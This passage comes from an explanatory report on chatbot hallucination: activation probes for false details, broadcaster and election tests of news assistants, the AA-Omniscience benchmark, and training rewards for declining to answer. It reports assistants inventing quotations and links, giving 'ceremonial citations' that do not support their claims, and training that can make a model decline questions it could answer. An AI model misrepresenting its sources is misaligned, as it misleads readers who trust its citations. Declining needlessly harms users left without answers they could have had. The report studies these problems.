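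Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 makes many mistakes. When the researchers set the best probe so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the true details in Llama 3.3 70B's long answers, it caught 72 per cent of the false ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 details, 20 of them invented. The probe would catch about 14 of these and also flag eight true ones. If only five were invented, it would catch three or four and flag nine or ten true ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong. The same probe therefore becomes less useful to readers as models make fewer errors.

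Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model and replace its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token scored too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but achieving a meaningful reduction in errors also removed about half of the correct answers. They do not consider the method ready for practical use.

### Falsehood or unfamiliarity

Probes seem to detect more than the uncertainty visible in a model's output. Two direct measures of that uncertainty are the entropy of the next token and the improbability of the chosen token. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, each had an AUROC of only 0.71. But a probe could outperform these measures without detecting falsehood itself.

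The labels are one reason for doubt, because a true detail that Claude could not confirm online counted as a fabrication. A probe could therefore score well partly by learning which details are hard to find on the web. Claude also labelled the data for both the training and the test on long answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its own experiment, which used one set of labelling rules for both stages, so a good test score may mean only that the probe has learned the rules. The mathematics results partly answer this objection, since whether a mathematical answer is right does not depend on what a web search finds.

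Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and tested it while that model processed the other models' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. Because the probed model had not generated the text, the probe can't have depended entirely on how the answer was produced.

Probes on larger models did better, but all the probes did worse on text written by larger models. The researchers suggest that a large model states true facts that a smaller one has not learned, so a probe on the smaller model cannot identify them as true. If so, the probe partly measures whether a statement is familiar to the model reading it. It might then flag an accurate account of why a party left the Finnish government talks in 2011 as readily as an invented one.

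This would fit the view of Cheang and colleagues that internal activity reflects recall more than truth. They recommend reporting a detector's results separately for errors that come from recall and errors that do not, because a single average can hide how poorly the detector catches the first kind. They also recommend checking answers against outside sources.

Common misconceptions are a hard test for the same reason. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.671 for one detector that read several layers of Qwen3-32B while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. That is better than chance, but well below what Obeso and colleagues' probes achieved on invented details. The comparison is only rough because the methods and models differ.

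Some false statements also have no single false word for a probe to mark. *Russian Ark* is a real film and Konchalovsky is a real director, but the error is in connecting them. Obeso and colleagues call such errors the main limitation of their approach. Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase in these cases, and the probes learned to do the same. In one legal answer, a probe flagged an invented arrest "at his residence in San Diego", although San Diego is a real place.

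*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect errors, but that pushing a model's activity along the same signal did not correct them. In Brzezinka's experiment, a similar intervention made Gemma 4 decline questions about Polish athletes. The two results are compatible because a model needs the missing fact to answer correctly but not to decline.

### From English to other languages

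Developers have far more labelled answers in English than in Finnish, so it would help if a probe trained on English also worked in Finnish. There is some reason to expect this. *CrossHallu* (2026), which tests the idea on English and Arabic, cites earlier evidence that the deeper layers of multilingual models represent meaning similarly across languages. The familiarity signal that Brzezinka measured also carried over from Polish to English.

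The results for trained detectors are less encouraging. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained detectors for four models on English data and tested them in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. These detectors did worse than ones trained on the test language. Detectors trained on all five languages did nearly as well as those trained and tested on a single language.

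Brzezinka's questions kept the same names in both languages, which may be why that signal carried over so well. A detector for whole answers has to work despite differences in grammar, subject and how words are divided into tokens.

If Finnish is like these languages, a detector would need some Finnish examples, though perhaps not many. Mu-SHROOM's 150 or so Finnish test answers are probably too few for both training and testing. *When Models Lie, We Learn* offers another source of examples, PsiloQA, in which a machine marked the false passages in the same 14 languages. Machine marking makes examples much easier to produce, but a detector trained on them may also learn the machine's mistakes.

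### Reading a closed model's answers

Outsiders cannot attach a probe to a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, because they receive only its final text, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The developer could run a probe and show users its warnings, but they could not directly check how well the probe worked.

Researchers have therefore started running the finished text through a second, open model and probing that model instead. An experiment by Obeso and colleagues showed that this can work, although all five models they tested were open. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, designed a detector for text from any source, including closed models such as GPT-4. It calculates 18 measures of the second model's activity, such as its attention to a source document, and combines them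 into one score. They trained it on 72,135 examples from five collections.

The size of the reading model made little difference. Singh and Paudel tested seven models, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest, and the models' AUROC scores were all within 2.3 percentage points. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, a Llama model with 3 billion weights did better than one with 8 billion.

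Obeso and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from larger readers, though these also had more adapter weights, which may explain some of the difference. The task probably matters too. A small model can check an answer against a document it is given, but without one it must have learned the fact already.

*Grounding Probes* also used RAGTruth and tested whether a detector must be trained on text from the model it is checking. Removing one model's answers from the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02. However, each probe works only with the reading model it was trained on. Also, one of the models that wrote the answers made errors in only 42 of 450 answers, too few for a precise result. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies the same approach to individual words, looking for the token where a false passage begins and the tokens where it continues.

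These methods are more promising for checking summaries than for checking answers about Finnish political history. A small open model used to check ChatGPT's account of the 2011 government talks probably contains less information about them than ChatGPT does. If a search first supplied newspaper reports of the talks, the small model would only have to compare the account with those reports, but the check would depend on the search having found the right ones.

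## Assistants that search the web: the test by Yle and other broadcasters

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer a question about the news. This should help with facts that are too recent or too rare for a model to have learned in training. In spring 2025, the Finnish public broadcaster Yle and 21 other broadcasters tested how well this works. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised the test with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

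### Thirty questions in 14 languages

The 30 core questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose the questions on which the most broadcasters had published material a chatbot could use, and did not try to trick the chatbots.

Each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish. For each question, the broadcaster started a new conversation and first asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

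Counting Yle's two languages separately, there were 23 sets of answers, each covering 30 questions and four chatbots, which would have made 2,760 answers. Some attempts failed, some chatbots refused and some answers went unrated, which left 2,709. Journalists rated these for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an issue "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, and judged each answer by the facts on the day it was given.

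### What the 45 per cent includes

The journalists found at least one significant issue, not necessarily an invented claim, in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent. Even an entirely true answer counted as a sourcing problem if it gave no link to a specific page. Accuracy, including that of quotations, was a significant problem in 20 per cent of answers, and missing context in 14 per cent.

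The table shows how much the chatbots differed. The last column leaves out quotations and comes from the EBU's raw counts.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the fewest serious factual errors. Its problem was with links, since 42 per cent of its answers didn't link to a specific page. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45 to about 34 per cent.

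Even the 20 per cent figure for accuracy problems covers outdated facts and misread pages as well as fabrications, so it is not a fabrication rate. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines and illustrates each of these errors but does not count them. Some were certainly fabrications. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave three quotations. Two appear to be invented, and the third was a reworded version of a real one.

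The chatbots refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, counting extra questions that some broadcasters added. In an earlier BBC test, the refusal rate was 3 per cent. A low rate is to be expected if training rewards guessing, but it is not in itself a fault here, because the organisers had picked questions that published news could answer.

### Yle's examples

NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When Yle asked Gemini in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. This denial invents no event, but it is still a fabrication if the model supplied it without a source. The error is the reverse of the one in the constructed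 answer about Petteri Orpo, because here the chatbot rejected a true premise. Gemini gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer with no sources, so it may not have used any search results.

On 28 May 2025, ChatGPT told Yle in Swedish that Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. A web search should prevent this kind of error, and according to the EBU, a source that ChatGPT cited had the correct information. The model was presumably trained on so much text in which Francis was pope that a new page did not outweigh it. ChatGPT also cited an irrelevant source, Wikipedia's article about Yle, probably because the prompt mentioned Yle.

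In a third case ChatGPT, again in Finnish, cited an article by Yle's EU specialist, Janne Toivonen, for the claim that Viktor Orbán had weakened the independence of Hungary's courts. The article did not contain this claim. This is a failure of faithfulness to a source. Others have often made the same criticism of Orbán, so a reader who checked only the claim would probably find support for it and miss the error. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

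### How a search goes wrong

An answer based on a search depends on which pages the search returns, how old they are and whether the model reads them correctly. If none of them contains the answer, the model can still write one.

The chatbot may choose an unsuitable page. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity took part of its answer from a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire. Other unsuitable pages are written by AI. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides to the American midterm elections, using addresses in every county. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a Senate race that did not exist. Errors often came from websites that also seemed AI-generated. In such cases, the search spreads a fabrication instead of preventing one, much as Google Scholar can spread an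 invented article.

An assistant can give a wrong answer based on a page that was correct when it was written. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. A Finnish news report from early June 2011 could mislead an assistant in the same way. It would correctly say that Jyrki Katainen's six-party talks had collapsed, but the same six parties later formed a government.

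A model can also misread a good, recent page. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11 per cent. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86 per cent. Both 25 and 219 appear in the source, so a quick look at it would seem to confirm the answer.

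Finally, the search may find nothing useful. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found no coverage on GPB's website and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not. ChatGPT gave the Canadian broadcaster CBC a link to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor any official EU policy of that name exists. Gemini and Copilot also invented links, some of them to broadcasters' own websites.

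Links make errors easier to find only if readers open them, and the journalists reported that checking one answer could take hours. A reader with less time can at least open the link for the most important claim, check the page's date and look for a sentence that supports the claim.

### Comparing the languages

The title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) also includes the words "regardless of language or territory". The full report is more careful and warns that the test was not designed to compare languages. Each of the 23 sets had only about 120 answers. Across the sets, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 per cent, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 8 to 40 per cent.

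Chance alone would put most sets of 120 within about 9 percentage points of the average, so it does not explain a range this wide. The cause could be the language, the broadcaster's website or how strict its journalists were. The report does not show where Finnish and Swedish fell in the range.

Checking whether an answer contains a link requires less judgement. The chatbots gave answers without any links less often in English than in the other languages, but even this difference might be related to the four broadcasters that tested in English.

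In a later test of newer models, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on the same day's news from six regional BBC services. These included the Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services, but not a Finnish one. The best chatbots got over 90 per cent right when they could choose from a list of answers, but did 11 to 13 per cent worse when they had to write their own. Searching for recent news can therefore work well, at least when the correct answer is among the options. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, also reports a gap between regions.

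### Objections to the broadcasters' test

Ordinary users seldom tell a chatbot which broadcaster to use. The EBU replies that the request did not stop the chatbots from using other sources, and that the journalists did not mark them down for doing so. But it suspects that the request caused one of Gemini's worst faults. In 54 per cent of Gemini's answers, a claim about sources was wrong or impossible to check, typically "according to" a broadcaster with no link to that broadcaster. No other chatbot had this problem in more than 4 per cent of its answers. The organisers did not repeat the questions without the request, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to Gemini's 72 per cent rate of sourcing problems. The request probably affected accuracy less, though GPB's example shows that it could lead directly to a false answer.

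Testing the free versions is easier to defend, because most people use them. But paid versions might have done better, and all the percentages are now old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o during the test, and its free version had moved to GPT-5 by mid-October 2025, before the results came out.

In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in the new test, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The first test used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, so the real improvement may have been larger. But the organisers had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so it included fewer fast-moving stories and was probably easier.

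The judges also had an interest in the outcome, since broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media companies suing OpenAI. However, the project teams checked that evidence supported each significant issue. The test did not include a comparison with news written by people, rated using the same rules.

The companies have said little about the results. In a statement to the BBC about the first test, OpenAI said that ChatGPT helps users find good content through summaries, quotes and clear links, according to DW, the German international broadcaster, which took part in the testing. The statement does not address the finding that many of the links fail to support the text.

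### Election questions in 2026

*Electoral Hallucinations*, by the British think tank Demos, describes a test of five services before the Scottish parliamentary election of May 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. In *The New Election Threat*, Robinson reports that Demos asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies on 27 March and found factual errors in 34.1 per cent of the answers.

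These errors were of several kinds. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* lists a wrong election date and wrong advice on whether voters need identification, either of which could be an outdated or misread fact. It also lists a candidate, an expenses scandal and a case of nepotism that were all invented. Old pages may have contributed to the errors. Política Argentina's *ChatGPT, Gemini y Grok bajo la lupa* reports that 44 per cent of ChatGPT's references were more than a year old.

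Forum AI, an American startup that evaluates AI models, ran a much larger test, described in *Introducing NewsBench*, in which four chatbots answered 3,136 questions about politics, the economy, health and other subjects. About 30 per cent of the answers contained a verifiable factual error. On election questions, the figure was nearly 36 per cent overall and nearly 52 per cent for Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI's headline claim that 90 per cent of election answers were flawed has the same weakness as the broadcasters' 45 per cent, because it counts political bias and poor sources as well as factual errors.

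The two tests rank the chatbots very differently for accuracy. The table gives the share of answers with factual errors. The Demos figures cover the Scottish election, and the Forum AI figures cover all subjects.

| Chatbot | Demos | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46% | 9% |
| Gemini | 22% | 25% |
| Grok | 9% | 43% |

The questions, the judges and probably the chatbot versions differed. Forum AI used other AI models as judges, after adjusting them until they agreed with its experts 86 per cent of the time. That is good enough to separate 9 from 43 per cent, but hardly to separate Grok from Claude, at 41 per cent. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need outside evaluation.

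Claude's answers had the best sources on average in Forum AI's test, but four in ten contained a false claim. One answer attributed two quotations to the congressman Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, when the article Claude used had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Because the source was good and the surname was right, the error is best described as a misreading. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the data, while OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment.

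Forum AI tested eight chatbots in the autumn, before the American midterms, and again found errors in nearly 40 per cent of answers about elections (UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*). For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, which was actually a week earlier. Google replied that it applies strict quality controls to election topics.

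Another test that autumn produced a far lower figure. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 5.1 per cent of the answers contained a clear factual error, although 13.9 per cent of those on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a connection meant for developers. The nonprofit said it had compared that connection with the ordinary website and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections and was still testing them.

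Part of the gap between 5 and 40 per cent may come from counting whole answers rather than individual claims. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's claims are false and the errors are independent. An answer with three claims has a 6 per cent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 33 per cent chance. The same model will have many more faulty answers in a test that requires long explanations or counts every small slip.

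### Before Finland votes in 2027

Newer models than those the broadcasters tested still give outdated facts. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports on a British test in which five chatbots answered the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots were mostly right, but on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

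A test in Hungary, another country with several parties, suggests how this might affect voters. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe invented five voters and asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini whom each should vote for in the 2026 election. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90 per cent of tests with a voter whose views closely matched the party's. Népszava's *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* attributes this to the age of the training text, which contained some 15 years of material about the governing party, Fidesz, and much less about Tisza, which had risen only recently. The test was small and could not prove this, but the explanation fits the evidence on rare facts. Most parties in the Finnish Parliament are decades old, so in Finland the problem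 would be more likely to affect new candidates and party leaders than parties.

The EBU said in 2025 that it wanted to repeat its research regularly. The BBC has since run a smaller test in Wales, before the May 2026 election to the Welsh parliament. Its journalists posed as voters and questioned five chatbots. All five explained the new electoral system correctly, but several gave inaccurate answers to other questions (CARE (2026)). Finland has a parliamentary election due in April 2027, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test in Finnish since Yle's. The government talks that follow may be harder for chatbots than the election itself, because who is negotiating with whom can change within a day, as it did in 2011. The broadcasters found some of the most serious problems in answers about fast-moving stories.

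## Answering or declining: the AA-Omniscience test and training to abstain

A chatbot that finds nothing useful in a search, or does not search at all, can still avoid inventing an answer by replying "I don't know". The chatbots that Yle and the other broadcasters tested hardly ever did so, but the answers were available in published news, so the test showed little about what a chatbot does when it lacks an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Omniscience to test this with hard factual questions and a scoring system that deducts points for wrong answers.

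### Short answers to hard questions

The first version of the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain that a system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the unclear ones. For example, it revised a question about which case dealt with "remoteness of damage" in contract law to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number.

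The models have no web search or other tools. Their instructions say that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. Another model then compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in a given unit and to one decimal place:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
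| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

A reply of "I don't know" followed by a guess also counts as "not attempted". In the example given to the grading model, the question is who first proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment, and the reply is "I don't know", with Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. The reply earns no points even though Ginet is correct, but it would have lost none if both names had been wrong. A model can therefore include a guess without risk as long as the guess is labelled as one.

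### Three ways to score the same answers

Suppose a model gives c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and abstains on a questions. Artificial Analysis calculates three figures:

- accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

AA-Omniscience deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, answering therefore improves the net score only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

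The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers altogether. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, so a rate of 60 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of the model's answers are false. Two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions show the difference:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 24 | 2 |
| Declined | 16 | 48 |
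| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 36 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 24/40 = 60% | 2/50 = 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers given | 24/84 = 29% | 2/52 = 4% |

Model A has the higher accuracy and model B the higher net score. Which one is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer loses x points, A scores 60 − 24x and B scores 50 − 2x, so B is ahead when x is above about 0.45 (10/22). Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use a penalty of 0.5, which would put the two models almost level, at 48 and 49.

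B's low hallucination rate doesn't show that it declined nearly half the questions. A third model that got one question right and one wrong, and declined the other 98, would have an even lower rate of 1 per cent and a net score of 0. MiniCPM5-1B may be a real example. It had the lowest hallucination rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 1 per cent, but has only about a billion weights. A model that small can't have learned many specialist facts, so it presumably declined almost everything.

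The net score has a similar but smaller weakness. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. Today's leading models score far above zero.

### The autumn 2026 figures

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. The lowest hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives a rate of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 per cent at maximum effort for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

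For some of these models the accuracy has to be worked out from the other two figures. If A is accuracy, H the hallucination rate and S the net score divided by 100, then S = A − H(1 − A), and therefore

A = (S + H)/(1 + H)

Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, so its accuracy was about (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or 59 per cent. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated this way.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
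|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | about 69% | 68% | about 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | probably 68% or more | probably 19 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | about 59% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | about 48% at most | 2 to 4 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its rank. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy, so Astra should have at least matched the older Fable 5.1. Argon's limit comes from the leaderboard, where third place had a net score of 46. Argon was not in the top three, so it can't have scored higher, which means it did not give a full answer to at least half the questions. Its 4 per cent is impressive, but Argon resembles model B more than a model that knows nearly everything.

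Out of every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 answered about six more correctly than Carbon and about 12 more incorrectly. Carbon is probably the better choice for a reader who can't check the answers.

A model can guess less and still give more correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The newer model may have recalled more facts but also declined some questions it could have answered correctly, so its accuracy might have risen further if it had abstained less. Both hallucination rates come from the first version of the test, while GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent comes from the second, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's models have begun to guess more again.

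OpenAI's own figures for the same models are very different. Fortune (2026) found that the launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company changed to 2 per cent later the same day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis agree that Astra fabricates less than its predecessor, but "hallucination rate" has no standard definition. Artificial Analysis calculates its rate only from hard questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and a rate that also counted ordinary questions and right answers would be much lower.

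The AA-Omniscience figures also call for some caution. GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original questions, which might favour OpenAI's models. The models also receive an explicit instruction to admit ignorance, which few users add, so the rates in ordinary conversation may well be higher. Memorised questions seem a smaller worry. Artificial Analysis made a tenth of the original questions public, and when it released version 1.1, the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

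The test now also counts towards a ranking that developers care about, Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the index, and 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5 per cent. Model A would gain 6 + 2 = 8 points from these two parts and model B 5 + 4.8 = 9.8. This is close to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues that developers penalise errors in the tests they already compete on.

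### Why ordinary training discourages "I don't know"

A model's factual knowledge is partly separate from its tendency to decline questions it would get wrong. In the 2025 results, larger models with downloadable weights were more accurate than smaller ones but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, had a better net score than several newer models that were stronger at general tasks.

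The two models that Kalai and colleagues compared on OpenAI's SimpleQA test show how much difference caution can make. By Artificial Analysis's definition, o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 97 per cent, while GPT-5-mini had a rate of 25 per cent and was only slightly less accurate. OpenAI has not said exactly how it trained the newer model to decline questions, but other researchers have published methods for doing this.

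Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. In a common form called GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same question and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. An ordinary reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

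Suppose the model writes eight replies to each of two questions. On an obscure one, six replies are wrong and two decline. On a more familiar one, five are right, one is wrong and two decline. The table shows how far each kind of reply lies above or below its group's average. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the rewards, which does not change the signs.)

| Question and reply | Ordinary reward | Three-value reward |
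|---|---|---|
| Obscure: declined | 0 | +0.75 |
| Obscure: wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| Familiar: right | +0.375 | +0.5 |
| Familiar: declined | −0.625 | −0.5 |
| Familiar: wrong | −0.625 | −1.5 |

With the ordinary reward, all eight replies to the obscure question earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them. The familiar question trains it not to decline. Training can therefore only make declining less likely, and in the *TruthRL* experiments the rate of declining soon fell to nearly zero. With a three-valued reward, the model learns to decline the obscure question and answer the familiar one. *TIAR* (2026) attributes a 19.1 per cent reduction in hallucination to this kind of reward.

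### When a model learns to decline everything

The three-value reward can also make a model decline too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that early in training, most of the groups of replies that affect how often the model declines contain only wrong answers and refusals, like the group for the obscure question above. The model then learns to decline so quickly that it may stop trying questions it could have learned to answer. Once all eight replies in a group are refusals, they all earn 0, so none is above average and training has nothing to reinforce.

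Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should prevent this. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues mathematically that this safeguard can also fail, and presents the result as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. A scoring rule that is sensible in a test may not be safe to use directly as a training reward.

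*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to avoid both extremes in models that search the web. Its method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the reward for declining depends on the question:

reward for declining = (1 − p) − P

Here p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, measured before this stage of training in a version that never abstains. P is a correction that the program adjusts during training when the model refuses too often or too rarely.

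If P is zero and p is 0.2, answering earns 0.2 on average and declining earns 0.8. If p is 0.8, the figures are reversed. The model should therefore answer when p is above 0.5, which is also the threshold under the three-value reward. If the program sets P at 0.3 because the model declines too often, the threshold falls to 0.35.

One possible weakness is that p does not change as the model improves. Suppose the model had a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly before training, and learning to search better has raised that to 60 per cent. Without a correction, answering earns 0.6 on average and declining still earns 0.7, so the model should keep declining a question it would now usually get right. The correction P reduces this problem, but it applies to a whole batch of questions, not only to those with outdated estimates.

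*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward for short questions, with 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer, even on questions it got wrong. After training, it declined 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure people and things, and 27.5 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

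The model still answered some questions, even though it could have earned the full reward by always declining. The paper's explanation is that training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the smallest change that earns the reward is to keep the confident answers and withdraw the doubtful ones. This seems right, but it means that only the constraint to stay close to the original behaviour preserves the correct answers. If that constraint is too weak, the model could learn to decline every question.

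### Rewarding an honest percentage

Declining is an all-or-nothing choice, and a user might prefer "probably 2001, but I'm only 30 per cent sure". Damani and colleagues (2025), whose method *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes as the closest to its own solution, train a model to answer and also state its confidence. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. With equal weights it is

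reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the model states 30 per cent, its average reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09), or 0.09. If it states 90 per cent, the average is −0.27. Honesty pays, and the best average for an answer with probability p of being right is p².

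This leaves the model very little incentive to be right when its answer is unlikely to be correct. An answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. If the Brier score counted twice as much as correctness, the obviously wrong answer would do better, because the answer with a 10 per cent chance would average −0.08 even if the model stated its confidence honestly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* concludes that correctness must carry more weight than the confidence score.

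Many readers would find an answer with an accurate confidence percentage more useful than a refusal. They could, for example, use a doubtful name as a search term while knowing not to quote it.

### Questions the model could have answered

AA-Omniscience treats all refusals the same, whether or not the model could have answered correctly. A researcher can measure how many correct answers are lost to refusals by asking the same questions again and telling the model to guess.

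In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini normally declined about 63 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points when it was told to guess. If it then answered every question and kept its earlier answers, it got about 9 per cent of the questions it had declined right and the rest wrong. By this rough estimate, declining prevented about ten wrong answers for each right answer it withheld.

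Other training has lost far more correct answers. In the more successful of Cheang and colleagues' two versions, Llama 3 8B declined to answer in 82 per cent of the targeted error cases, but also on 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously got right. At those rates, an imaginary model with 60 right answers and 40 errors of that kind would be left with about 42 right and 7 wrong. Its net score would rise from 20 to 35, even though it had lost 18 correct answers. If each wrong answer deducted only half a point, the original model would do slightly better, with 40 against 39.

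How much a wrong answer matters depends on the task. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it contrasted factual questions with programming, where an attempt that may fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Similarly, a user who wants the title of a half-remembered novel can quickly check a guess in a library catalogue. Checking a claim about why a party left government talks may take hours, so declining to answer is more useful in that case.

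### What users notice

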